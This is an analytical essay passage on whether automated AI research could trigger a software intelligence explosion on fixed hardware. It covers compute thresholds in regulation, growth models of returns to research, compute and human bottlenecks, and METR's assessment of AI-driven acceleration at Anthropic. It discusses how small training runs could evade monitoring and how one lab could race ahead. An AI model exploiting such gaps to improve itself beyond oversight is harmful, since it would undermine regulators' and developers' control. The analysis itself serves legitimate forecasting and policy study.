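Governments that regulate advanced AI often use training compute to decide which models to cover. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies above 10^26. A training run of 6 × 10^22 FLOP is less than a hundredth of the European threshold. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of people and groups around the world to be able to train a superintelligence once the method is known. He thinks that knowing where all the giant data centers are and what they are running would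 help governments only slightly.

Some proposals set much lower limits. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, published a draft international agreement. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22, and require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Byrnes's ten H100s would not have to be registered. A run at his higher estimate would be large enough to require monitoring, but inspectors might never learn about it. The draft also restricts research into more efficient AI methods, so that better methods don't make the limits on chips useless.

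Byrnes doubts that anyone could enforce such a restriction. In *Foom & Doom 1* he writes that the dangerous work consists of people experimenting with toy models and posting the results online. He recalls that US export controls on an algorithm failed to stop it from spreading, and that courts later struck the controls down. He also worries that campaigns against language models help researchers who want to replace them, because they can say they dislike language models too.

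His pessimism depends on the first dangerous version needing little compute. If Greenblatt is right and it needs a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses during childhood, the training run would take about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the European threshold and far above the limit in the draft agreement, and regulators could look for the run in a large data center. They could do so until the method became efficient enough for small clusters, which might take a year or two if Byrnes is right about how quickly researchers approach a ceiling.

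## Whether AI research by AI could cause a takeoff on fixed hardware

Byrnes's forecast depends on a method that nobody has found, but another version of the expectation that superhuman AI will arrive suddenly on existing computers needs only more of what AI companies already do. In this version, AIs running in a company's existing data centers look for new ideas. When they find a more efficient method, the company can run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, on the same chips, and these look for the next improvement. A software intelligence explosion is runaway progress of this kind while the stock of chips stays about the same.

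In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, focus on software partly because a company can use better software almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. They estimate that once AI does expert-level research at about today's running costs, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. This resembles the hardware overhang of 2010, except that a few companies own the spare machines.

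Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes most progress as incremental. Engineers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, while inventions like the transformer come years apart. Even if progress takes the thousands of small improvements Hanson describes, a million AI researchers might work through them quickly enough to cause a sudden takeoff. But in the MIT experiments, small refinements since 2017 had done little for pretraining efficiency. If AIs are good only at refinements, they may speed up the part of pretraining research that matters least.

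### Measuring diminishing returns

The loop speeds up only if good ideas don't become scarce too quickly. Researchers describe this with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort to date. With *r* = 2, doubling the total effort makes software four times as efficient, while with *r* = 0.5, the total effort must quadruple to make software twice as efficient.

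Let *S* be software efficiency and *R* cumulative research effort, each starting at 1:

*S = R^r*, and therefore *R = S^(1/r)*

Once AIs do all the research, the amount they do each day is proportional to *S*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers:

*dR/dt ∝ S*

By the chain rule, efficiency grows at the rate

*dS/dt = r·R^(r − 1)·dR/dt ∝ S^(1 − 1/r)·S = S^(2 − 1/r)*

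This is the 2008 growth equation with *k* = 2 − 1/*r*, so each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last only if *r* is above 1.

The table assumes that AIs take over the research when efficiency is growing sixfold a year, the central estimate for leading models in 2025, and that *r* stays the same afterward.

| *r* | *k* | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Total efficiency gain by then |
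|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | never | – |
| 1 | 1 | never | – |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 3 years | 1,000,000-fold |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 18 months | 1,000-fold |
| 1.9 | 1.47 | 13 months | 130-fold |

The last column matters as much as the one before it. At *r* = 1.2, progress becomes ten times as fast only after twenty doublings of efficiency, compared with seven at *r* = 1.9, and software may not have room for twenty. At *r* = 0.8, progress takes more than two years to slow to half its initial pace, and software becomes sixteen times as efficient during that time.

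Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that gives central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation. A 2025 model by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, published by Forethought, used a central guess of 1.2 for *r* and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought it about 60 percent likely that an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and about 20 percent likely that it would fit in more than ten.

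Those ranges include very different futures, and the way researchers estimate *r* is prone to error. They usually divide the past growth rate of efficiency by the past growth rate of research effort. If efficiency triples every year while effort doubles, *r* is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. The result depends heavily on what counts as effort. Suppose a company's staff doubled but the compute it used for experiments quadrupled. With a weight of 0.55 for staff and 0.45 for compute, effort grew 2.7-fold, and *r* falls to 1.1.

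### Experiments need chips too

Research requires experiments as well as thinking, but the derivation accounts only for the thinking. When the stock of chips is fixed, a chip that is running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the compute for running AI researchers, for their experiments and for training new models. A shortage of any of these could hold up progress.

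If a million AI researchers share the experiments that a thousand people used to run, each gets a thousandth as many. Whether that matters depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for scarce compute, but if σ is below 1, adding only one of the two soon stops helping.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ at 2.58 from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years, and the companies used much more of it per employee, as we would expect if compute is a good substitute for people. With σ that high, an explosion needs only *r* above 1.

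Whitfill and Wu then asked what happens if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments a company can run, and each one has required more compute as models have grown. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without more experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get so much easier to find as software improves that human researchers could have set one off by themselves, which they find fairly implausible.

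Both estimates come from just 27 observations, one for each company in each year. The lower one also relies on a shaky assumption about how much compute companies use for research, which they don't publish. Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments a company had enough compute to run never changed. They warn that the result could be badly wrong if that number did change.

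Anthropic's figures suggest that a tenth of its compute for one quarter may now be enough for five training experiments of 10^26 FLOP each. A company with fixed hardware could therefore still train a much larger model by moving chips from other work.

AI researchers might also learn more from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, a company can run a thousand times as many on the same hardware. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs and may get better at it, though they call the evidence on compute mixed. Extrapolation is hardest for methods whose benefits depend on scale, such as the transformer.

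There is also a middle case. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, quotes a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt:

*research speed-up = (labor speed-up)^0.55 × (compute growth)^0.45*

If compute stays fixed, a thousand times as much labor makes research about 45 times as fast, but this needn't lead to an explosion. With these weights, progress keeps accelerating only if *r*, measured against labor and compute together, is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8, which is near the top of the range that Chan and colleagues report. A company that automates research could therefore make very fast progress for a while and then slow down.

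Some forecasts rule out a software-only explosion by assumption. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which better algorithms come from spending on compute. Its forecasts show what follows if finding ideas requires compute, but they are not evidence that it does.

### Work left for people, and work that takes time

AI may take over most research tasks years before it takes over the last few. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a limit for that period. Suppose AIs can do a share *α* of the tasks, people have to do the rest, and σ now measures how well one task can replace another. If σ is below 1, then even unlimited compute can raise research capacity above the human-only level by at most a factor of

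*(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))*

With σ = 0.5, the limit is fourfold when AIs can do half of the tasks, 100-fold at 90 percent and 10,000-fold at 99 percent. With σ close to zero, the limit at 90 percent is only tenfold. The remaining human work could hold progress back for years, then quickly stop mattering much as AIs learn the last tasks.

Kwa found some evidence on σ in Anthropic's programming records, which showed engineers producing eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each piece of code was worthless without a matching amount of other work. Even if coding came to take no time at all, researchers would have only twice as much time for the other work, so code output could at most double. An eightfold rise suggests that code depends less strictly on other work, and Kwa thinks σ is probably at least 0.5. This argument assumes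 that researchers aren't writing code of little value just because it has become easy, but they may well be.

Training also takes time, and a large run can last three months or more no matter how capable the researchers are. Companies can shorten the wait by making training more efficient or by repeatedly improving the same model after pretraining. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how far either approach can go.

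### Gains that came from bigger machines

Another problem is that past progress may overstate what AI researchers could achieve without larger training runs, because some methods work better at larger scales. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture-of-experts networks. Suppose the design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 FLOP but fourfold in a run of 10^25. A measurement taken after companies have scaled up would show the fourfold gain. Training runs would not scale up this way during a software explosion, so such methods would contribute much less, and the true *r* would be lower than the measured one.

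The longer people wait before measuring, the larger the correction. If a company discovers a method like the transformer and compares it with the old one only after a year of growth in compute, the extra compute inflates the measured gain by about 60 percent. If it compares its methods every three months, the inflation is about 12 percent, because the new method soon becomes part of the baseline. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, and concludes that scale dependence probably would not slow an explosion significantly. He asks companies to publish the measurements that would settle the question.

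This is a good defense of estimates made inside the companies, but it doesn't cover estimates from long public records. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, drawing on the MIT experiments, estimates that pretraining efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but would have risen only 155-fold if every run had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. That is about half as many doublings. An *r* of 1.9 calculated from the larger figure would fall to just under 1 if calculated from the smaller one.

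The same analysis gives a reason the correction might be too pessimistic. Very large machines may make many methods worthwhile that nobody could have recognized on small ones. If compute stopped growing now, AI researchers could still search for methods that work at 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, scales that people have had little time to explore. Past gains at 10^18 FLOP are weak evidence of how many they would find.

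### How much AI already helps

By May 2026, according to Anthropic, its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software, up from a few percent before February 2025. Code per engineer increased eightfold, though this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, as the company says. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, made people about four times as productive as they would have been without AI.

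METR (2026) criticized an earlier survey of this kind for its small sample, framing and coarse answers, and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a fourfold acceleration of labor very unlikely. Kwa thinks that coding tools alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. By the rule of thumb above, that makes research as a whole about 1.7 times as fast, because experiments still need compute.

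Tests of particular skills are easier to interpret. With each release, Anthropic asks its new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another test, a team of Claude agents worked on how a weak AI can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak AI's performance and that of the strong AI when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using $18,000 of compute.

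The agents designed their own experiments, which goes beyond tidying code. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models, as we would expect if the compute objection is right.

Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when its researchers had chosen a poor next step, and had Claude suggest one without seeing the outcome. Another copy of Claude, which was shown the outcome, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. This shows quick improvement in a skill that many people expected to remain human, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's staff, because the company picked moments when people had chosen badly.

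### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal records. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

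Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the pace of improvement on Anthropic's combined index of test scores since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every company's models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

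Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. That conclusion bears directly on the objections about compute and human work, but its supporting analysis was also redacted, which Mowshowitz (2026) regrets in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

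In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

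The blogger nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation of the faster pace in a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's report appeared. Large-scale reinforcement learning may have sped up progress once at OpenAI and once, later, at Anthropic. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI programmers for that. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025.

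That would fit the lower figure of 1.4 for all companies combined. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the change in late 2025. A single gain from reinforcement learning would leave Anthropic on a new steady trend, whereas research help from AI should make progress accelerate again as the models improve.

### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI's pretraining figures show a sharper break. Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham found that log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. GPT-5.3 and its successors then improved quickly.

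AI systems doing research may have contributed, but human work could explain much of the sudden progress. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger models. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its training problems, applied its accumulated improvements and used more of the computing power it already had. This would be a small hardware overhang inside one company. It would have produced the abrupt result that Sandberg predicted in 2010 without requiring an AI to improve itself.

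The break may also be partly an artifact. OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the method of measurement shaped the curve. Broader measures of capability didn't jump in the same way. On 5 December, METR hypothesized that this is because models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text as they work on a problem, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model could get much better at prediction and still gain little on tests if it made poor use of long reasoning.

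Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki expects a similar burst of progress in AI training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Such a burst would be easier to attribute to AI if companies recorded where the ideas came from.

### How sudden, and how local

Doubling the pace means two years of progress take one, which is much slower than a takeoff lasting hours or months. The doubling happened while people still directed the research and companies were quickly adding chips, so it can't show that *r* is above 1 on fixed hardware. But it did surprise well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

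If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates slowly at first and then quickly. At *r* = 1.5, with the same starting pace as in the table, progress takes 18 months to become ten times as fast, and then only eight weeks to become another ten times as fast. The acceleration is continuous, but the last stretch would fit the old descriptions of a sudden takeoff. A three-month training run would be the greatest obstacle during that stretch, so a company would have to make most of its gains then by modifying models it had already trained.

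The same arithmetic applies to a lead over rivals. Suppose two companies automate their research three months apart, each with *r* = 1.5 and neither learning from the other. When the second company starts, the first has software 1.6 times as efficient. Fifteen months later, the first company's software is about 14 times as efficient as the second's. With *r* = 1 the ratio would have stayed at about 1.6, and with *r* below 1 it would have shrunk. Whether one company gets far ahead therefore depends on how quickly returns to research diminish, as well as on who starts first.

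Real companies learn from each other, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has kept a clear lead so far. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If a few withheld passages could do that, some of the important ideas must be short enough to leak, which would help rivals catch up. The company can keep these ideas out of a public report, but it has to share them with the people and AIs doing the work. Another large company that obtained the ideas could start using them at once, but a small outside team would still lack the data centers.
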